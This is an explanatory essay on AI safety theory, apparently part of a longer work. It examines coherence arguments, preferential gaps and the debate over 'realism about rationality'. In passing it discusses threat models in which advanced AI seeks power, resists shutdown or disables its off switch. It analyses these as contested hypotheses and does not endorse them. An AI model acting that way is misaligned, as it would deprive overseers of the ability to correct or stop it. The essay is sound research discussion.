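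To defend the independence axiom, Yudkowsky adapts Allais's paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. He imagines a person with these preferences and a switch that selects between the first two options, initially set to the certain $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether the person receives the selected option or nothing. Before the toss, the choice is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin lands the right way, the person now prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back, ending up two pennies worse off than if they had left it alone.

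The example works on someone who doesn't plan ahead, but a person who foresees the second payment can refuse the first, or move the switch once and resolve to leave it there. Yudkowsky concedes that his examples are not proofs, calling them "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He takes the real argument to be the Complete Class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald.

### What the cited theorems prove

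The coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Unless an agent's preferences fit a single utility function whose expected value it maximises, the agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the preferences of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit a single utility function whose expected value they maximise.

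Many writers go on to infer that such systems will seek power and resist shutdown. That inference needs further premises about what the systems value.

Support for premise 1 is supposed to come from mathematical results. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, describes two kinds. Some show that an agent without consistent preferences must be following a dominated strategy. Others show that beliefs or decisions with certain properties correspond to a particular mathematical structure, and these need not mention dominated strategies. Premise 1 requires a result of the first kind that covers every way of failing to maximise expected utility, including having a preferential gap.

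| Result | What it assumes | What it proves | Does it presuppose complete preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | Axioms about preferences between acts with uncertain results | The agent's preferences fit one probability function and one utility function | Yes, as an axiom |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Axioms about preferences between propositions, including propositions about the agent's own acts | The agent's preferences fit a probability function and a utility function | Yes, as an axiom |
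| Dutch book arguments | The agent has one price at which it will buy or sell each bet | Some set of bets guarantees the agent a loss if its prices break the rules of probability | Only between bets and sums of money |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief are numbers that combine in certain consistent ways | Degrees of belief are probabilities, apart from a change of scale | No, because it does not concern preferences |
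| Complete Class theorem | Every outcome already has a numerical value | Policies that avoid domination maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities | Yes, through the numerical values |

The theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, start from axioms and do not imply that breaking an axiom leads to a loss.

Dutch book arguments do concern losses. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They are offered 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the deal at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accept, losing a fifth of an apple for certain. Yudkowsky also describes a more elaborate case with abstract events, illustrated here with weather. A bookmaker prices a $1 bet on rain at 60 cents, a $1 bet on thunder at 70 cents (with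 a refund if it doesn't rain), and a $1 bet on both at 20 cents. The consistent price for the last bet is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A customer who sells ten of each of the first two bets and buys ten of the third gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without thunder. This is a good reason for beliefs to follow the rules of probability, but it gives an agent no reason to rank an egg against an album.

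The Complete Class theorem comes closest to supporting premise 1, because it links domination directly to expected utility. Suppose an agent must choose a plan without knowing whether it will rain.

| Plan | Value if it rains | Value if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 4 | 0 |
| Picnic | 0 | 4 |
| Nap | 1 | 1 |

Neither garden nor picnic alone dominates the nap, but an agent that tosses a coin between them gets 2 on average in either weather, which is more than the nap's 1. The nap also fails to maximise expected utility whatever the chance of rain, because at least one of the other two plans always has an expected value of at least 2. Wald's theorem generalises this match between avoiding domination and maximising expected utility for some probabilities, under technical conditions such as a finite number of possibilities.

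The theorem derives the probabilities but takes the 4s, 1s and 0s as given. These numbers place every outcome on a single scale, and an agent with a preferential gap has no such scale. So the theorem shows how an agent with complete preferences over outcomes must handle uncertainty, but leaves open whether an agent's preferences over outcomes are complete. Some defenders have since tried to justify completeness. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post co-written by Elliott Thornley and listed in LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, denies that any theorem proves premise 1.

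### An expected utility maximiser that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour can count as coherent. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the resulting history above every other. Shah's objection would stand even if premise 1 were proved.

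Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let a history *h* be a full record of everything the robot observes and does up to some final time, and define its utility as follows:

*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is a twitch, and *u*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

The robot controls its own actions, so twitching forever has an expected utility of 1, the maximum, whatever it believes about the world. The robot therefore maximises expected utility, and its utility function ranks every pair of histories. The same method works for any fixed rule of behaviour. Histories in which every action follows the rule get a utility of 1, and all others get 0. It even works for the agent that drives between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, which wastes no fuel if it values histories in which it keeps driving.

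This is consistent with the earlier result that no utility function can represent preferences with a gap, because the function above reproduces only the robot's behaviour, not any judgements behind it. An agent with a gap between two careers still has to do something, and a utility function over histories can reproduce that behaviour too.

If utility functions may depend on whole histories, the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of every machine, so it can't be used to predict what any machine will do. Omohundro's inferences about power and survival also fail. The robot would have to stop twitching to fetch a spare battery or disable its off switch, and its utility would then drop to 0.

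### Restricting preferences to final states

Defenders reply that the argument is about preferences over final outcomes, not preferences of this kind. Yudkowsky's examples concern how much pizza or fruit an agent ends up with, or how many lives are saved, regardless of how it got there. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) develops this reply, which two states are enough to illustrate.

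Suppose the world is in state X or state Y. The agent makes one move, either staying or switching, and the world then ends. Utility depends only on the final state. A policy specifies what the agent would do from each starting state, so there are four possible policies.

| If it starts in X | If it starts in Y | When the policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Switch | *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y) |
| Switch | Stay | *u*(Y) ≥ *u*(X) |
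| Stay | Stay | Only if *u*(X) = *u*(Y) |
| Switch | Switch | Only if *u*(X) = *u*(Y) |

An agent that always stays could have moved from X to Y, so staying in X is optimal only if X is at least as good as Y. It could also have moved from Y to X, so staying in Y is optimal only if Y is at least as good as X. Both conditions hold only if the agent is indifferent between X and Y. The same reasoning applies to an agent that always switches. So two of the four policies are incompatible with preferring one final state to the other, although a utility function over histories would fit all four.

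The example assumes that each action has a certain effect, that the agent can reach either state from the other, and that it doesn't care what happens along the way. It also assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do from both starting points. An observer who sees only one run learns only that the agent ended in X or in Y, and either result fits some utility function that favours one state over the other. Because the example involves no probabilities, it supports the claim that the agent maximises utility, but not the claim that it averages utility over uncertain outcomes.

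With more states, the restriction excludes a smaller share of policies. If there are *n* states and the agent can move from any of them to any other in one step, it has *nⁿ* possible policies. A policy is incompatible with caring about the final state only if every state is the destination from some starting point, and *n*! policies meet this condition. Any other policy fits an agent that values all its destinations equally and the remaining states less. With three states this excludes 6 policies out of 27, and with ten states about one in 2,756. If an observer knows that the agent is not indifferent between any two states, the restriction excludes far more policies, because the agent must then head for the same best state from every starting point. With ten states, only ten of the ten billion policies do so.

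Resources add a further constraint. Suppose each switch costs a penny and the agent prefers more pennies to fewer, other things equal. An agent that always switches will go from X with ten pennies to Y with nine, and from there to X with eight. It must therefore like Y with nine at least as much as X with ten, and X with eight at least as much as Y with nine. It would then like X with eight at least as much as X with ten, which contradicts its preference for more pennies, so no utility function over final states and pennies fits this policy.

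The reply therefore answers the triviality objection, but only by adding an assumption about what the agent cares about. It also assumes completeness, since the aim is to find a single utility function over states. An agent with a preferential gap between X and Y might stay wherever it starts. The two-state analysis can only classify this agent as indifferent, and no trade in the example would distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

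Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest link between coherence and goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah is right that coherence does not logically require such behaviour, but a pressure towards coherence could still push agents towards it. An agent that cares about fruit and notices that its trades waste fruit has a reason to change them. The twitching robot has no such reason because, as AI Impacts points out, coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

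### Can a real machine be coherent, and what would that tell us?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes two further objections, which would apply even if avoiding dominated strategies did require maximising expected utility. One is that maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation. If a plan's result depends on 50 yes-or-no facts, a machine that checks every combination must consider 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which takes 13 days at a billion a second. With 100 facts, it takes about 40 trillion years. Shortcuts exist for problems with a helpful structure, but no known shortcut works for all problems.

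A machine that only behaved as if it maximised expected utility would still have to solve the same problem by some other method, because its behaviour would always have to match the exact answer.

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both saw this difficulty. Omohundro called acting rationally with limited computation the central practical question, and Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. The best answer is that an advanced machine could approximate a maximiser closely enough that we could predict its behaviour by treating it as one. Yudkowsky adds that people might be unable to spot the remaining errors. If a machine goes in circles only in ways too subtle for humans to notice, it should still look coherent to them.

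This answer is convincing for mistakes of calculation. A chess program that can't examine every line of play still plays to win, and a stronger program gets closer to perfect play. But a preferential gap isn't necessarily a mistake of calculation. If an agent has no exchange rate between literacy and longer lives, more computing power won't help it approximate one.

Even an approximation has to be worth the effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. A machine might gain more by learning about the stock market than by removing an inconsistency that nobody can exploit. Smith, by contrast, argued that countries whose collective choices don't maximise a utility function would lose out over time to those whose choices do. Majority voting is a problem for his argument because it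 can produce cyclic preferences. If three board members rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Company boards vote this way in competitive markets and survive, which suggests that this kind of vulnerability may do little harm in practice.

The other objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is that people can infer little about a system from its coherence alone. This is close to Shah's point, but it still holds under the restriction to final states. Agents that maximise the number of people cured, the number of chess games won or the amount of money in an account are all coherent, and someone who knows only that a machine is coherent can't tell which of these it will pursue.

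The best answer combines coherence with evidence about a system's goals. If a company trains a system to earn money over several years, we have some reason to expect its preferences to concern future money, and we can then apply Omohundro's reasoning about resources. But this prediction rests mostly on the evidence about training, and a system that reliably prefers more money to less may still have gaps in its preferences between many of the other things it affects.

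## From 2018: realism about rationality and what the limit of intelligence tells us

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected advanced machines to approximate an ideal agent closely enough to make their behavior predictable. This assumes that such an ideal exists and resembles the machines people will actually build. In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published an essay that named the belief in such an ideal "realism about rationality" and explained why he doubted it. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, people had discussed the general idea before under other names, and they disagree even about what the debate is about.

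### Momentum and fitness

A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects intelligence to be more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Biologists rely just as heavily on fitness, but they can't write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, so the equation would need something close to a full description of the animal's body, genes and surroundings. Ngo thought further research would not remove this difficulty.

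He listed nine ideas that seem natural to someone with this mindset:

- A simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal decision theory.
- An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most of what human minds do, will very probably be an agent.
- Theories of knowledge should rest on Turing machines (idealised computers) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output).
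- A body of evidence fixes how confident a reasoner should be in a claim, even if the reasoner has limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people. According to this theorem, by the same Robert Aumann who questioned completeness, ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree.
- Some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics.
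- It makes sense to ask what humanity would want after an idealised process of reflection, which Yudkowsky called "coherent extrapolated volition".
- Contradictory preferences or beliefs are very bad, even when they have no clear bad consequences.

Ngo did not claim that all nine are false. He was fairly optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world in general, but less so about using it to describe intelligent thought. His main evidence was that human and animal brains are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to a brain that people have built. He acknowledged that people can do many things evolution never prepared them for, which is some evidence that their intelligence has a general core. But an animal can also thrive in a place where its ancestors never lived, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple equation.

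The list does not include completeness. The closest item is about contradictions, and a preferential gap, such as the one between law and the clarinet, is not a contradiction. A realist about rationality could also accept gaps, because the multi-utility representation is a simple and general theory of agents that have them.

A conversation about both subjects prompted the essay. A friend told Ngo that accepting a contradiction in one's moral views was like accepting that 51 is prime. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food, where people with strong enough tastes may ignore a demand for consistency. The friend answered that a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if his brain were orders of magnitude larger. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be an odd collection of modules, as people are, and that there might be "no canonical way" to scale him up.

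If he was right, we might learn little from the limit of intelligence about what a particular agent will come to want. Suppose we could enlarge the mind of the person choosing between law and the clarinet. A better memory might lead her to settle on law, a more vivid imagination might lead her to settle on the clarinet, and some other improvement might leave the gap in her preferences. Someone who knew only that her preferences would eventually be complete could not predict which career she would take.

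### Kosoy's case for a simple theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, replied that fitness is a poor example of something that resists formal treatment. Biologists can define it as the expected number of descendants, and they routinely use mathematical models of evolution. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, mentioned the Price equation, which has a simple form when offspring inherit a trait unchanged:

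change in the average of the trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its number of offspring, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much *w* and *z* rise together. Suppose half of a population has a gene (*z* = 1) and leaves three offspring each, while the other half lacks it (*z* = 0) and leaves one each. The average number of offspring is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the share with the gene rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from a half to three quarters. The equation is exact, but the 3 and the 1 are inputs to it. Kosoy was right that a precise theory can exist even though, as Ngo rightly said, no simple formula derives those numbers from the animals' bodies.

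Kosoy then asked when we should expect a simple theory. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets. A general theory of planets, covering which shapes are possible and which are likely, can be much simpler. She thought a human brain was like Africa because its details depend on biological hardware, ancestral environments and accidents of evolution, but a theory of all possible minds need not include those details.

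This answers the argument from messy brains, since a messy example does not rule out a tidy theory of the whole class. Kosoy's positive argument is weaker. She considered rationality more fundamental than physics, because it governs how people find the correct theory of physics, and inferred that it must have a simple theory. Ngo compared this to analysing noughts and crosses with mathematics, which is far more complicated than the game. A later commenter who sided with Ngo accepted that rationality might be fundamental in some sense, but saw no reason why it should therefore have a simple core.

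Another reader offered a counterexample from computing. The schoolbook way to multiply two tables of numbers with *n* rows and columns takes about *n*³ steps. Faster methods take about *n*^2.8 or *n*^2.4 steps, and each is more complicated than the last. With a thousand rows, and ignoring constant factors, the three methods take about 1 billion, 250 million and 16 million steps. If better methods of thinking also keep getting more complicated, the best minds may be the hardest to describe.

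Kosoy thought that either there is a best method that mathematicians can find and understand, or methods improve without end and become ever harder to find. In the second case, she expected that mathematicians could prove it, and that this would itself be a simple theory of the subject. AGI would then probably take much longer to arrive, she thought, because evolution used enormous resources in its search that people cannot easily match.

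The reader was not satisfied, because machine learning can produce a program that works well but is too long and tangled for anyone to prove much about it. Kosoy attributed this to the field being young, and pointed out that people built engines before they had thermodynamics. That history is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a similar theory will be found for neural networks.

Even Kosoy expected the theory to have limits. She compared it to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they require. A programmer can learn from complexity theory that a problem is hopeless for large inputs without learning the best program for small ones. She also thought that nobody could predict a powerful optimiser's exact output without comparable intelligence or much more computing power. So on her kind of realism, we should expect the theory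 to establish general properties of agents, such as safety guarantees, but not to predict each decision.

She also argued that if it is ill-defined whether people prefer A to B, then it does not matter morally which of the two a powerful machine's goals favour. On this view, designers could give a machine complete preferences even if the preferences of the people it serves have gaps, and could fill those gaps as they liked.

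### Would a theory of ideal agents reach real machines?

Much of the argument over Ngo's essay was about "agent foundations", a research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI was trying to understand reasoning and decision-making well enough to make advanced AI safe. Ngo had said that his doubts about this work were closely tied to his doubts about realism.

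Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, denied that realism was the crux. He thought that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this hardly affected whether people should study it. Biologists find fitness worth studying without worrying about exactly how real it is. Demski compared agent foundations researchers to people who notice similarities across many animals and want someone to invent the theory of evolution. He suggested that it would have been better to contrast momentum with the bystander effect, a finding in social psychology, than with fitness, since evolutionary theory is already quite mathematical.

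Another commenter went further and denied that there is a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence "out there in the world". The commenter still worked on agent foundations, because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about the things those words describe.

The belief did matter to Filan. He expected a theory of limited reasoners to be about as neat as electromagnetism, which engineers can apply only after measuring how particular materials behave. If he came to think that theories of rationality could be no more precise than explanations of why the industrial revolution began in England, he would be less interested in learning theory and more interested in experiments on neural networks.

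Rohin Shah, who had argued that any behaviour can count as coherent, raised a more practical doubt. He thought MIRI's strategy required three things to be true: that people can learn more about ideal agents than they already know, that this knowledge will help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it will arrive in time to affect real systems. He agreed with the first, somewhat agreed with the second and disagreed with the third.

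He explained his doubt with an example from programming. Someone who adds two numbers in Python can ignore how the computer stores them, because the answer is practically always right. Programmers can therefore build many layers on top of addition. A less precise theory supports only conclusions close to it. For example, someone who understands natural selection can infer that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, which is only one step away from the theory.

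*Something like realism about rationality* arranges Shah's case as three premises.

1. People find it very hard to use imprecise theories to build things two or more levels above them.
2. Real AGI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

The page contrasts this with Ngo's original doubt. Ngo seemed to think there may be no such theory, whereas Shah could accept that there is one and still expect it not to help much with real systems.

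Filan disputed the first premise. Management theories are imprecise, yet firms that follow good management advice become more productive. The founders of the United States built a government on an imprecise theory of liberty. Shah classed these as cases one level above the theory. Filan agreed that layers are a problem, since each can fail independently. If each of five layers has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. But he noted that engineers can design a layer to tolerate faults in the one below, and a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail.

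Demski replied that a safety argument doesn't have to predict everything a machine does. Computer security experts don't usually need an exact model of the attacker, and prefer an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that an abstract theory of rationality makes it hard to be confident in such assumptions.

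Demski and Shah were both pessimistic that the theory would arrive in time. But Demski was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it, so he worked on the assumption that it would arrive in time. Shah granted that theory looks better if people must get everything right before a sudden jump in capabilities, because they could not learn from experiments first. How fast capabilities grow therefore matters at least as much to this dispute as the degree to which rationality is mathematical.

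### The limiting case

Demski's criticism led Ngo to restate his view in 2020. He distinguished studying how something functions from studying its nature. For example, people could learn how electricity functions by relating voltage, current and resistance, long before they knew it was a flow of electrons. Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but now accepted that it was trying to understand the nature of intelligence.

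Ngo still objected to studying the nature of intelligence by considering perfect intelligence. Einstein made progress in physics by imagining extreme speeds, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have infinitely many children. Even given the theory of evolution, he did not think that perfect fitness made sense. He now defined realism about rationality as the view that intelligence remains well defined in the limit. In a note added to the original essay, he wrote that the core disagreement was over how much we can learn about the AGIs we worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

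The restatement is clearer than the original, but it combines two separate doubts. One is that the limiting case might make no sense, which is what Ngo thought about perfect fitness. The other is that it might make sense but still be a poor guide to real machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has preferential gaps in 40% of the pairs of options it might face, and that every tenfold increase in computing power halves this share. The gaps vanish in the limit, but after three tenfold increases the machine still has them in 5% of pairs. A theorem about the limit would not show how quickly the gaps close or which ones close last.

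Demski partly agreed about perfect rationality but rejected the description of his field. In his account, agent foundations inherited the ideal from Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities and maximises expected utility, and its researchers have been trying to dismantle it ever since. His main example was logical induction, MIRI researchers' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has not had time to prove or refute. An ideal reasoner would not need this method, because it would already know all the consequences of its beliefs. Demski admitted that logical induction still needs a vast amount of computing power, because the researchers began with the ideal and tried to make it more realistic.

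Ngo thought this strategy would achieve little if the starting point was incoherent. Demski answered that the starting point had already proved useful. Gamblers can make many decisions well by estimating probabilities and averaging their winnings, and probability theory grew from this into a precise tool for statisticians. This is good evidence that an idealisation can help real reasoners. But gamblers already have money as a scale of value, so the example gives no reason to expect an agent without such a scale to acquire one.

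### Near-term systems and distant superintelligence

Even if the limiting case accurately describes a distant superintelligence, it might describe the first dangerous systems badly. Ngo expected this because human brains and neural networks are both messy, and becoming smarter need not make them less so. Yudkowsky's reply, that people would not notice an advanced machine's remaining mistakes, depends on the machine being much more capable than they are. It is much less persuasive for a machine about as capable as its makers, or better than they are at some things and worse at others.

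The middle ground might not last long, however. Ngo later described a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, when he and Yudkowsky discussed the language model GPT-3 in 2021 in *Ngo’s view on alignment difficulty*. Someone who expects a sharp break along that spectrum has a stronger case for reasoning from the far end.

Shah put less weight on the limit for a different reason. He argued that researchers can study existing machine-learning systems directly, and that even imprecise ideas about these systems may help, because those ideas are only one step from what people want to make safe. He compared this to studying antidepressants by observing animals that take them, without first working out what makes an animal fit. Demski replied that people might build capable machines blindly, with a lot of computing power, but would need deeper understanding to make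 them safe with high confidence.

The argument continued in 2025 under a post called *Agent foundations*, which describes the field as the study of a real phenomenon, agents, by almost exclusively mathematical methods. One critic wrote that researchers in the field try to understand agency by considering extreme intelligence, much as string theorists try to understand particles by considering extreme energies. He doubted that the field's ideal models were relevant because researchers had persistently failed to connect them with real systems. A researcher in the field answered that most of the work, including Demski's and Ngo's, is not about idealised superintelligence. This weakens the critic's description of the field, but work that uses a different method would still have to yield predictions to answer his main complaint.

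### Convergent rationality

In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger discussed a claim that would connect near-term systems to distant ones. Under this claim, which he called the convergent rationality thesis, AI systems become more rational, or more like agents, without limit as their capabilities grow without limit. He thought it was still too imprecise to simply accept or reject. But he suspected it was behind many disagreements, because people at MIRI gave it serious weight and most machine-learning researchers did not believe it.

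His example was a machine that can consider only a narrow range of hypotheses about the world. It might pursue a goal very competently without being highly rational. According to the thesis, with enough computing power and contact with its surroundings, the machine would tend to widen that range, perhaps by acquiring resources and eventually by modifying itself. If so, building something that was not an agent would not be enough to keep people safe, since it might become one.

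Shah thought advanced AI would probably be goal-directed because of what people want, not because of a general law. In his view, people will use AI to achieve their goals, they have some idea how to build goal-directed systems, and they don't know how to build a superintelligent system that serves their goals without having any of its own. Krueger replied that he intended his thesis to hold even if nobody designed machines to have goals. Shah then said he did not know what the thesis meant, and suspected it was false.

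They did agree that a machine that always cares only about the next five seconds is less rational than one with stable aims. At the start, it will accept a large loss in the sixth second for a small gain in the fourth. Two seconds later, it cares about everything up to the seventh second and wishes it had not made the trade. Convergent rationality would predict that such a machine changes, but neither identified a mechanism that would make every capable machine do so.

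*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* argues that a powerful system needs an internal search that maximises some metric, and that this metric is its utility function. Fixed rules of thumb can work in a simple domain, but they become unmanageable as the domain grows more complex. For example, it would be hopeless to predict how a table will move by applying rules about its individual particles. A powerful system must therefore be able to produce new rules for new situations, and the post concludes that this requires the internal search.

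The argument for flexibility is plausible, but its last step assumes completeness. A search could score every plan on two metrics and discard any plan that another plan beats on both. This search would improve plans, but it would not rank all of those that remain. It could also use different metrics for different problems. So a system could become very good at finding plans and still have the incomplete preferences that a multi-utility representation describes.

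Krueger also warned against basing the argument for danger on rationality. He imagined a machine that could turn any matter into copies of itself once a minute. If we ignore the problem of transport, one gram of these machines would outweigh the Earth after 93 doublings, or about an hour and a half. They would change the world enormously without having preferences in any meaningful sense. Shah replied that AI companies are trying to increase intelligence, not replication speed, so intelligence is the more sensible thing to worry about. That is a fair point about priorities, but Krueger's example does show that something can have a large effect on the world without complete preferences.

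### An argument that the ideal fails even in the limit

Most of Ngo's critics and supporters could agree that a perfectly rational agent would at least have consistent preferences. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* denies that a superintelligence would come closer to this ideal as it improved. It begins with a model of a machine that performs three operations.

1. It turns signals from its sensors into internal variables.
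2. It works out how those variables relate to one another, which gives it a model of the world.
3. It ranks the possible combinations of models and inputs.

The operations take time, so the model always relies on slightly old data. This hardly matters in ordinary life, because the latest data are a good guide to the present. But the machine can also use its model to imagine situations it has never observed. A plan might then come first, fourth or tenth in its ranking, depending on facts it has no information about. According to the essay, this is not an ordinary lottery, because the machine has no basis for assigning probabilities to those facts, or even for listing all the possibilities.

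The essay gives the example of a scientist who decides to search for alien life, which might lead to an invasion, to peaceful contact, or only to a Nobel prize. The scientist considers the arguments for each outcome equally good and chooses the search for its own sake. The essay argues that this choice does not follow from a coherent ranking, but that it isn't dominated, because the scientist values the search whatever comes of it. A superintelligence that kept making discoveries would have to choose such goals all the time, so greater intelligence would not bring it closer to maximising expected utility.

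Readers found the model hard to follow. One objected that the internal variables seemed to be the weights of a trained neural network. Those weights are fixed once training ends, so the reader couldn't see what relationship between them the second operation could find.

A more basic problem with the example is that an action with several possible results does not occupy several places in a ranking of results. Suppose peaceful contact is worth 10 to the scientist, invasion −10 and staying at home 0. If searching can lead only to peaceful contact, with probability *p*, or to invasion, its expected utility is 20*p* − 10, which is a single number for any given *p*. If the scientist cannot settle on one value of *p*, they may have a preferential gap between searching and staying at home, as with the bet on the new medicine, but their ranking of outcomes is still consistent.

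If the scientist values the search itself, a utility function over whole histories can represent that too, as it could for Shah's twitching robot. The essay considers a version of this objection and replies that the answer depends on how finely we distinguish choices. That reply doesn't answer the objection, because finer distinctions make it easier to find a utility function that fits the choices. The essay does give a reason to expect gaps that come from ignorance, even in a very capable agent. If each discovery raises new questions, more intelligence will close some of these gaps and create others.

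### Ngo changes his mind

In the 2025 discussion, Ngo said his position had changed dramatically over the previous few years, and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism. He had come to think that researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He agreed with another commenter's description of a broad field that includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Pascal's on probability, and added game theory as a central example.

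When a reader asked for a full account of the change, Ngo could only link to the closest thing he had written. His reasons are clearer from his research, which aims at a "scale-free" theory of intelligent agency, one that would apply the same principles to the parts of a mind, to a whole person, and to groups such as companies and countries. In a later post he wrote that evidence from economics, sociology and politics could therefore improve technical work on AI safety, and vice versa. His earlier objection was that minds are messy collections of parts, and this theory would be about how such parts combine into agents.

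One problem he hoped to solve this way concerns an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and reasons about its own program. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if the agent is going to take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" is true. An agent that proves this statement too early may take the $5 because of it. Ngo imagined one subagent working out the value of the $5 and another working out the value of the $10. The whole agent would choose correctly only if the two subagents reasoned about each other in the right way, and he hoped a scale-free theory would specify how they should do this.

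He was building on several existing frameworks, including active inference, which treats action and perception as ways of reducing the gap between what an agent predicts and what it observes, and picoeconomics, which treats a person as a marketplace of competing interests. Another is ergodicity economics, which studies how gambles turn out for one person over time. A bet that multiplies someone's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability gains 5% on average. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who keeps staking everything will almost certainly be ruined. Such examples make the simple average look less like the obvious standard of rationality, although an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth avoids this ruin and is still an expected utility maximiser.

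A critic of the project thought that a naive scale-free theory was bound to miss things people care about. He guessed that selection and the amount of computation required could explain some patterns. For example, companies might plan about ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt them sooner, and ants in a colony cooperate because they survive or die together. But these factors would not explain how millions of people built a country that could defeat its rivals and start a space programme.

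Ngo changed his mind about whether intelligence has a deep and general theory, but this does not commit him to the view that agents have complete preferences. If an agent consists of parts that want different things, a good theory of agency might explain why some of its preferences stay incomplete and others do not.

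## From 2021: whether the ability to steer outcomes means an agent gets what it wants

Even a correct general theory of intelligence would not establish that any particular machine has goals or achieves them. A different argument, which uses no axioms about preferences, starts from the work that people want machines to do. Building a factory or running a company takes years, and plans for such work keep going wrong. A machine that reliably finishes the work must keep finding new ways to reach the same result, so it behaves as if it wants that result.

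We can break it into four steps.

1. Competence: people will build systems that reliably finish long tasks in a world full of surprises.
2. Persistence: a system that does this must keep steering towards an outcome when obstacles appear.
3. Stable goals: such a system has goals of its own, which last from one task to the next and extend into the long run.
4. Success: a capable enough system with such goals will achieve them.

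### Problem-solving as search

In a September 2021 discussion on a chat server, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about the link between ability and goals. Ngo thought people might build machines that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to pursue goals. He expected systems trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the machinery that humans use to act. He offered GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could reason to a degree without behaving much like an agent.

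Yudkowsky replied by describing problem-solving as a search. A problem-solver considers possible moves, designs or plans, works out what each would lead to, and looks for one whose results score highly. If proving theorems and running companies both have this form, a system that is very good at one is close to being good at the other. By analogy, he said, someone might train a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but nobody could train one to drive red cars very well without also making it able to drive blue ones.

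Ngo answered that evolution had selected humans for activities similar to taking over the world, such as taking over a tribe, but had hardly selected them for science. A machine as good as Einstein at science might therefore be much easier to build than one equally good at conquest. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a machine might prove a famous open theorem by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do, but he did not expect such a machine to help much with making AI safe.

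The comparison with cars is a good reason to expect abilities to spread from one kind of problem to another. It is a weaker reason to expect goals to spread with them, because a system that could plan a conquest on request may not be trying to conquer anything.

### From competence to persistence

Soares put the argument more directly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He proposed that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. The definition leaves out feelings and internal design. Soares borrowed an example from Yudkowsky to illustrate it. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals.

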